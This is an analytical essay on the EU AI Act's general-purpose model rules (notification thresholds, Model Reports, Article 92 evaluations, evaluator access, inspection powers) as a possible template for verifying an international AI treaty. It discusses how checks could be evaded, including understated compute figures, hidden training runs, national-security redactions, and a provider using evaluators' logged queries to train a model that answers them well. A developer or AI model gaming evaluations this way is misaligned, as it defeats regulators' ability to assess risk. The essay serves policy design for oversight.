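# The EU AI Act's general-purpose model regime as a template for international AI verification

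## What is the EU regime, and what would it mean to use it as an international template?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law that regulates AI across the Union's 27 member states and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce it against the companies that develop them. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the governance researcher Joel Christoph (2026) counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI models. Governments and scientists have begun to call for international oversight of these models. An agreement between states would need a way to check that its parties comply, and the EU regime is a working example of a public authority checking AI developers.

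### Models, providers and the AI Office

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Examples include the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The Act calls a chatbot or a hiring tool an AI system, and the model is a component of that system. A provider is a company or other body, based anywhere, that develops a model and places it on the EU market, which means first making it available in the Union in the course of business. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a reference site on the Act, explains that a foreign developer comes under Chapter V when it offers its model in the Union, on its own or inside one of its own products.

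Every provider of a general-purpose model has some documentation and transparency duties, which are lighter for free open-source models. The rules are stricter for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that a very capable model could cause or spread. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

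Whether a provider belongs to the stricter class usually depends on how much computation it used to train its model. Training consists of a vast number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Once the total for a model exceeds 10^25, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that it will. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 800 years to reach 10^25, and 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days.

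The threshold is a proxy for capability, and it becomes outdated as training compute grows. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used to train such systems. At that pace, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use more than ten times the threshold, so the presumption now covers a much broader class of models than the few most advanced ones.

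The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office. Article 88, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office can demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and, as a last resort, have a model taken off the market. The Commission can also impose fines.

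*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst, describes the Act's core as product-safety law and its provisions on general-purpose models as a later addition that departs from that design. Each member state's market surveillance authorities enforce the product-safety part, policing AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or access to public services. Under Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, those authorities can only ask the Commission to act. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert, after which the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. In every case, the decision is made in Brussels. Christoph contrasts this with the Union's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some of them under-resourced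 and inconsistent according to critics.

### Timeline

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V duties begin for providers of new models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over Chapter V begin |
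| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | New starting dates for the high-risk rules |

For a year, then, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as a first tool of choice and says they will continue alongside the formal powers.

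The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems in 2026, but the law firm WSGR confirms that the powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. The amendments also enlarged the AI Office's role in one respect. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, whereas the earlier text required the model and the system to have the same provider.

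### Verification and an imagined agreement

Verification means gathering and checking evidence that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Wasil and colleagues' definition requires that states can detect a violation, and they want the warning to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that verification lets a compliant state show the others that it is keeping its word, which matters just as much to an honest party.

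Suppose a group of states signs an agreement whose only rule is that each party must report and test every training run on its territory above a threshold measured in FLOP, as in the Act. The agreement would have to specify which operations count toward the total, which dangers the tests must cover, and when the report is due.

Each party then makes a declaration, for example that a certain company trained a model at a certain data centre between March and June, that the run took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that the company tested the model for the listed dangers, with the results attached. A verification body, an international organisation that works for all the parties, checks the declaration. It can send inspectors, repeat some of the tests, or compare the site's electricity use with the declared computation, though Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only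 large violations. The body might then find that the declaration is accurate, or that the site drew enough power for a second, unreported run. Finally, the other parties respond, with measures ranging from requesting a correction to withdrawing some benefit under the agreement.

A party could break this agreement by lying about a run that it reports or by not reporting a run at all. Repeating the tests helps catch lies but not unreported runs, because those have no declared model to test. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for hidden runs through satellite images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence, none of which needs the suspected state's permission. The search is plausible because a very large run takes thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of power, and TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN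 Scientific Advisory Board.

The imagined agreement resembles some existing proposals. The Board's brief describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. The imagined agreement would only oblige states to report and test, which is fairly close to what the EU already demands of companies.

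The EU regime is relevant to the declaration. A government cannot report training runs that it does not know about, and Chapter V sets out a procedure for making companies tell a public authority about their models and for testing their answers. The Board observes that rules in the EU, the United States and China already include self-reporting by developers, but adds that this does not replace external checks. A government may itself want to conceal something, and a law that a regulator applies to companies does not obviously address that.

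Researchers disagree about how soon the technology for verification could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found much less agreement about checks built into computing hardware. Expert estimates for these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a late November paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, still describes the available mechanisms as unequal in maturity and in need of testing. These judgements are compatible if the easier methods are ready first, and the imagined agreement would have to begin with those.

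No international body of this kind exists as of early December 2026, and heads of government are still asking for one. In September, the leaders of some twenty countries and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed it when the Dutch government published the text (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most because the leading developers are American and Chinese. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body to oversee the containment of models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of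 incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

Existing international institutions discuss, study and test AI. In July 2026 all UN members met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, the first dedicated meeting of its kind according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced models, lists its priorities as research, common testing practices, guidance and inclusion. Neither the UN dialogue nor the network has authority to inspect a developer or rule that a state has broken a promise.

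### Three meanings of "template"

Using the EU regime as an international template could mean creating a world-level AI Office, setting up an international audit of national regulators, or reusing only some parts of the EU regime. These proposals are very different, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

A world-level AI Office would take the role the Commission has now. Under the imagined agreement, a developer in California or Hangzhou would notify the international body directly, give it documents on request, and open its model to the body's testers. The EU is a partial precedent. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the Union has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it by treaty, so Chapter V is already a case of sovereign states giving a common institution authority over companies. But they also describe the legal system that supports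 this authority, which has regulations that bind companies directly, a common court, and national courts that apply Union law. An international body would start with none of this, and its member states would have to grant it by treaty.

In an audit of national regulators, each party would set up an EU-type regulator under its own law to oversee its companies, and the international body would examine whether that regulator did its job. This is usually called jurisdictional certification, because the body certifies a country's regulation rather than a company's conduct. Under the imagined agreement, the developer in Hangzhou would report to a Chinese authority, and the international auditors would study that authority's rules, staff and files. States might accept this more readily, since commercial and military secrets could stay within the country. However, the auditors would learn about the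 companies largely from the regulator whose diligence they are supposed to judge.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, while the centrally enforced powers kept their date. One stated reason for the delay was that member states had been late in setting up their national authorities. Another was late technical standards, so the difference in timing cannot be attributed to national authorities alone. Still, if some EU governments could not get their authorities ready on time under a law that bound them, a looser group of states would probably find it harder.

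The most modest proposal is to reuse parts of the regime. Negotiators could borrow the EU's notification form and its two-week deadline, its rules on access for outside evaluators, or its expert panel with the right to raise an alert, and decide separately who supervises whom. Under the imagined agreement, all parties might declare their training runs on a form that European regulators had already tried out. Christoph describes a version of this when he writes that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if it yields "portable" compliance information. He also describes the alternative, paperwork that meets a legal requirement but reveals little about safety. Such paperwork would be as unhelpful in a treaty as it is in the EU.

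Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act is "not well-designed to be exported", because it builds binding law around technical standards and relies on institutions unfamiliar to many outside the EU. Their objection concerns the whole Act, and it does not apply to Chapter V in quite the same way, because that chapter departs from the product-safety design they mainly criticise. The objection is weak against borrowing a form or a panel, but much stronger against creating a world-level AI Office, because the AI Office's authority over companies is the part of Chapter V that depends most on the EU's legal system.

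## Could the EU's notifications and documents serve as international declarations?

Developers that sell in the EU already owe the AI Office much of the information that a declaration under the imagined agreement would contain. The Act itself requires some of this information, and the rest comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that details how providers can meet the Act's duties.

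### Reports under the Act

Article 52 allows two weeks for notifying the Commission, and that period can start before a model exceeds the threshold. This is because developers plan large training runs well ahead and allocate the computing resources at the start, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The notice must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An international body would want the same early notice so that it could prepare its checks before the run ended.

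The provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must substantiate this argument, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also put a model in the strictest class on its own initiative, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It must publish a list of the models in the class, so other governments can learn that a model exists without seeing the notice.

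Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes Annex XI, which lists the minimum contents. They cover the model's architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the origin and amount of the training data, the computation and time that training took, and the energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider also includes its evaluation results and describes its adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

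A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Annex XI's minimum list omits the data centre where the training took place and the dates of the run. The AI Office can supervise a model on the European market without knowing where the developer trained it. A verification body would need both the location and the dates to check a declaration against power records or satellite images, so it would have to add them to its form.

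Article 55 sets out the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Only the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" requires them to send anything to the AI Office. The Act does not set a deadline in days.

### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties in Article 55 into ten commitments with named documents and fixed deadlines. The table combines these with the reports the Act itself requires.

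| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model above the threshold | Commission | Within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or knowing that the model will |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which is due within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release |
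| Model Report | AI Office | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | AI Office | Within five business days of approval, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models |
| First report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
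| Later incident reports | The same authorities | At least every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | The public | Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The Framework describes how a company manages risk across all its models. It defines tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. States would probably resist putting such a forecast in a declaration, since it would reveal to rivals how fast they expect to advance.

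In the Model Report, which covers a single model, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It gives the results of all relevant evaluations and describes how it ran them, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The company must also mention developments that change the wider risk, and one of the Code's examples is a technique that makes distributed training easier. A verification body would want to know about such techniques, because a developer that can spread a training run over several sites can hide it more easily.

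The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

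The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Samwald and colleagues add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That principle would also be useful in a treaty, since governments are at least as reluctant as companies to admit it. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

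The European Commission does not get the same documents from every developer. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and says xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a company that has not signed show compliance in other ways, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, but warn that it may face more requests for information. A treaty would have to require the same form of declaration from every party, or the declarations would be hard to compare.

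### A worked notification

Engineers often estimate the compute for training a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. The model uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

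For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The model is above the threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission. On the 10,000 chips assumed earlier, the run would take about 35 days and cross the threshold on day 29, but the notice is due much sooner. If the developer settled on these numbers a month before training, the two-week notification period would end before the run began.

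The Commission's guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, calculated from the chips used and how long they ran. A treaty form could require both estimates so that inspectors could compare them. But the developer would still supply both, and a small misstatement could determine whether it had to give notice. If the company in this example reported 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, its total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 and it would not have to give notice. Coarse physical measurements might not reveal a 20 per cent difference.

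### What the compute figure misses

The simple estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose the same model had learned from only 7.5 trillion tokens, for a total of 9 × 10^24 operations. Generating 5 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, would add 2 × 10^24 and take the model over the threshold even before it was trained on those attempts. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, so a provider cannot stop counting after the first stage. A treaty would need an equally broad definition and a rule on which of these operations count.

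A second company may do the later training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 4 × 10^24. A company could use slightly less than that on reinforcement learning, perhaps greatly improving some dangerous skill, and have no obligations to the Commission for it. An international agreement with the same rule would have the same gap.

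Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get capability for little compute. A model with 20 billion parameters that learns from 5 trillion tokens of those outputs uses 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission includes the larger model's compute when it decides whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. A treaty could apply the same rule to its own threshold. The rule would work well enough when one company makes both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute the larger model took to train.

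The total does not include compute spent at the time of use. A model may solve harder problems when it has longer to reason or can make many attempts, so its abilities can grow after the provider has sent its notice. The Code lists an increase in compute at the time of use among the reasons for updating a Model Report, and a company can make it a trigger for new tests, but this helps only with models that are already in the strictest class.

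Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, calls the threshold a crude proxy that risks covering far more models than the drafters intended. The drafters expected the strictest rules to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at a time, while the threshold covered about 33 models in July 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models. The criticism carries more weight because Prović works at the AI Office. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

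That defence is stronger for a treaty than for the EU. Rival governments could probably agree on how to count operations long before they agreed on which test results make a model dangerous. They would also need a way to change the threshold. The Commission can amend the Act's threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but amending a treaty's might require every party's consent.

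### A common reporting format

Forms and definitions are the easiest part of the regime to reuse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already released a sample Safety and Security Framework into the public domain (METR, 2025). Prović finds that the substance of the Code, apart from its copyright rules, also builds on principles that governments and companies had already accepted in the G7's Hiroshima Process and at the Seoul AI summit. The EU mainly added templates, deadlines and legal force. Article 53 also lets the Commission set methods for calculating compute and energy use, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Negotiators would need such methods before they could use a compute threshold.

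Some definitions would need rewriting for the imagined agreement. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effect on the Union market, and several deadlines depend on when a model is released there. The start of a training run would be a better reference point.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, makes the fullest case for reuse. He describes a single pipeline in which evaluations produce claims about what a model can do, documents carry those claims to other regulators, and incident reports show where the claims were wrong. He wants every Model Report to contain a standard summary stating which version the company tested, how much access the evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, what statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation met local requirements without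 ordering a new one. Christoph warns that without a common structure, a developer might have to prepare five different packages for five jurisdictions.

The proposal standardises how evaluators report their work but lets them choose their methods. Christoph thinks it could spread without any treaty, because a company that has prepared one good set of documents would rather reuse it than write another. He also admits several obstacles: qualified evaluators are scarce, evaluation methods change faster than the standards for comparing them, and the criteria for a serious incident are still partly unspecified.

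Christoph cites the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting as a sign that the EU is aligning itself with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has its own framework for AI incident reports. The draft does seek such alignment "wherever possible" (European Commission, 2025), but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the reports that Article 55 requires for general-purpose models.

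A larger limit is that Christoph's format could work well among Japan, Canada and Australia and still fail to bring in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. He says his economic argument applies most directly to countries that import AI, while those with industrial ambitions may prefer domestic systems even at a higher cost. The format also gives a foreign regulator little reason to believe a report, although it makes the report easier to understand.

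*The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London policy institute Chatham House, defends the Code's value abroad on different grounds. It argues that the Code clarified the most comprehensive AI law in the world and gave other governments a playbook for making such rules democratically. By Prović's account, more than 1,000 participants contributed over eleven months. Chatham House wants the AI Office to publish a frank report on how the drafting went and to share the findings with the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes.

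Chatham House also records the complaints. Some civil society groups said that American technology companies had privileged access to the drafting, others said that the speed and technical detail kept people out, and the US administration opposed the EU's approach as a whole. Chatham House finds it encouraging that most companies signed despite their protests, but suggests that they did so to avoid legal and reputational trouble. A treaty body could not count on that motive. The playbook would help states decide what a declaration should contain, but would do little to help them check whether it is true.

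### The provider's own account

Under the EU regime, the company counts its own compute, chooses the method, runs or commissions most of the tests, and writes the argument that the risks are acceptable. The Code provides some material for checking, since the AI Office can ask for additional random samples of a model's outputs and outside evaluators may send it details of their access directly. But the company normally selects the samples, and it may do without outside evaluators if it justifies this under the Code's conditions.

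Under Annex XI, a provider that does not know how much energy its training used may estimate it from the computing resources used. This is reasonable in a product file, but in an international declaration the estimate could not be used to check the compute figure, because the two would agree even if the compute figure were false. A verification body would need metered electricity data instead.

Self-reporting works in the EU partly because a model on sale is hard to hide. Customers use it, competitors study it, and the Commission may designate a model it learns about even if the provider hasn't notified it. A training run is easier to hide because it has no customers. The Commission can also demand further documents, test models itself, and fine providers. In its guidelines, it promises "increased trust" to companies that sign the Code and says it will focus on whether they follow it. An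 international body could hardly offer a government the same trust for signing, because the government might be helping a company hide something.

### Secrecy and Article 78

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion protects companies, but a verification body would want to keep its files for many years, because a false declaration may come to light only when a later one contradicts it.

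The Code contains an exception that would be much more damaging in a treaty. A company must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. In the EU, this spares an American or Chinese developer from breaking one law to obey another. Under an international agreement, the state making the declaration would also write the national security law, so it could lawfully redact whatever it did not want the other parties to see.

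Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where this is necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned that guarantees adequate protection. Under such an arrangement, the Commission could share a Model Report with a Japanese regulator, but it is not required to. The arrangement can be multilateral, so a group of regulators could build a common pool of reports.

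The paragraph does not mention international organisations, so a world-level AI Office would need another legal basis, such as a treaty that the EU had joined. Jurisdictional certification has the same problem if the auditors work for an international body and want to read a regulator's files on particular companies.

Companies would have practical reasons to object as well. A Model Report describes the measures that protect a model's weights from theft. An American developer may let the AI Office read this but refuse to share it with an organisation that has Chinese inspectors, just as a Chinese developer would object to American ones. If companies expected their reports to be shared with such an organisation, they would probably write less in them, which would weaken the AI Office's own supervision.

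Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. This is a little harsh, since Article 53 makes a summary of the training content public and reserves the technical documentation for authorities and the representative. A treaty would need a finer division. All parties might see the amount of compute, the dates and the site of a training run, while the treaty body's inspectors read the test results and the national regulator keeps the details of the architecture and security. The parties would then have the figures that are easiest to share, but would have to rely on the inspectors to tell them whether the figures were right.

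## Could the EU's model evaluations serve as international inspections?

Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself, or appoint experts to test it, instead of relying on the provider's account. A verification body under the imagined agreement would need a similar power to check the test results that states declare.

### From suspicion to a request for access

Suppose a provider reports that its model cannot break into industrial control systems, and independent researchers then publish a demonstration in which it does. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate the model. The Office may check whether the provider complies with the Act if a request for information has not settled the matter. It may also investigate a systemic risk without requesting information first, but only if the model belongs to the strictest class. Either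 way, the Office must consult the Board, which has one representative from each member state, but it does not need the Board's consent.

A compliance evaluation therefore follows a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the provider's technical documentation and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose and deadline of the request, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The law firm Orrick (2024) compares this power with the Commission's requests in competition cases, which can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts that the Commission values as evidence of a company's true intentions. In the example, an early draft of the Model Report might show that the company's own testers had already carried out the attack.

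The researchers' demonstration could also lead to an evaluation through the scientific panel. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the strictest class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may use information that members gathered on their own initiative.

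The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the scientific panel's members to vote for an alert. The Commission has recruited 60 experts, the maximum, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page, so an alert needs 31 votes. The AI Office has two weeks to decide on an alert, starting only when it accepts the alert as complete, and it can ask for more information before then. It can then close the alert without acting.

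The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. A third of the panel's members must support the request, and the AI Office must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. Only the member in charge of the task and up to two colleagues may read what the provider sends. The panel can make the AI Office consider a suspicion, but it cannot start an evaluation or test a model on its own authority.

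Before it requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This is sensible with a cooperative company, which might explain why its tests missed the attack, and the Office would learn what kind of access to ask for. But a company with something to hide would learn that an evaluation was coming.

### What the evaluators can reach

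Article 92 mentions access to a model through APIs, which let other software send it requests and receive its answers, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more detailed. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

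The Commission requests access by a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum connection speeds. Without them, a provider could grant access too slow for an evaluation, which may need thousands of attempts at a task.

The access may include:

- requests through an API
- the source code
- the model's weights
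- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running

Evaluators' access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other restriction materially impedes the evaluation.

Each kind of access lets evaluators check different things. Through an ordinary API, the evaluators in the example may find that the model refuses to attack a control system, but they would not know whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard is blocking it. With the weights, they could train the model further to stop it refusing, and then try again. They could inspect the running system for hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help them check which model reaches customers. The Commission cannot demand all of this access every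 time, because the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could read the evaluators' questions might train its next model to answer them well, or work out what the Office suspected. The draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text mentions only disabling it.

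### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can find outside experts through an open call and may use that call to draw up a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the contracting procedures in the Union's financial rules.

An expert must be independent of every AI provider, including those not involved in the case. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, probably because evaluators are scarce, as Christoph describes, and many people who know how to test these models are likely to have worked with a developer. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose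 AI models*.

The experts must declare their interests, promise confidentiality and follow security protocols, which the Commission assesses before it appoints them. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, but it has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

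### Testing and its result

In the example, the evaluators might have the model attack a simulated factory 3,000 times. A single working attack would disprove the company's claim. If every attempt failed, the evidence would be weaker. When n independent attempts all fail, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about

3 / n

which here is one in 1,000. This limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. With better tools or more time, the model might still succeed.

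Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation contains a pass mark or a rule on when evaluators have tested enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access alone cannot fill this gap. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

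The gap would cause more trouble in a treaty. The Commission can settle the question, subject to review by the EU's court, whereas two governments might run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether it had passed. The hypothetical agreement avoids some of these disputes because it only requires parties to test and report, but it would still have to specify how many attempts count as a test and which tools the model may use.

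After an evaluation, the Commission can drop the matter, request corrective measures or make a provider's commitments binding. Christoph compares these commitments to the remedies a company can offer in competition law to end a case without a formal finding that it broke the rules. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages. The draft had allowed 14 days, as the law firm CMS reported in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

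The provider can also see the evidence, but normally only outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted file. The provider must name them in advance, and they may not be its employees. States could use a similar arrangement if one of them disputed an inspector's finding. A few trusted people on each side would read evidence that neither government wanted to circulate.

### No right to search

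None of these rules lets the Commission enter a provider's premises, interview its staff or seize its records. Article 92 gives it technical access to a model. The terms "internal access" and "infrastructure" in the implementing regulation might lead to a visit, for instance if the company's own building were the only safe place to work with the weights. But the visitors would be there to test the model and could not search the company's other files. An implementing regulation is supposed to work out the details of powers the Act already grants, so it would be a weak basis for a right of entry.

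The Commission has much stronger powers in competition cases. Orrick explains that the Commission can take statements, enter a company's premises, carry out unannounced searches (dawn raids), and seize documents.

In 2026 the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over some AI systems. Its officials may enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call in the police. Where national law requires a court's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, written while member states were still negotiating the text, called the inspection powers comparable to those in competition law.

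These powers cover only the AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. Those are most systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to the Omnibus's recitals, general-purpose models fall under Article 88 instead.

| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75a | Competition cases |
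|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes, within the Union | Yes |
| Question people in person | Only in a voluntary dialogue | Yes, during an inspection | Yes |
| Take records from the premises | No | Copies | Yes |

If a company makes both a chatbot and the model inside it, the AI Office can search the company's Dublin office to investigate the chatbot, but cannot order the same search to investigate the model. The AI Office might still be able to use documents from that search in a case about the model, because Article 75a allows their use for the purposes of the whole Act. It is uncertain whether the EU's court would accept this.

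Model evaluations may move closer to inspections. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, and the AI Office, in its *Call for participants*, has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". A team working beside a company's engineers would notice things that can't be seen through an API. However, the team would need the company's consent to enter unless the EU changed the law.

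A verification body would need the missing powers more than the AI Office does. An engineer may know about an unreported training run, and maintenance records may show that thousands of supposedly idle chips were in use for a month. Article 75a would be a better starting point for a treaty's inspection clause than Article 92. But the Article 75a power applies only within the Union, where it relies on national police and courts. An international inspector would depend on the police and courts of the state under inspection.

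### Which rules a treaty could reuse

Negotiators could adopt the access rules almost unchanged. The list of access types, the minimum speeds and the ban on restrictions that impede testing would make it harder for a party to formally grant access while obstructing the tests. Because the rules contain little about particular test methods, they would become outdated more slowly than a list of benchmarks.

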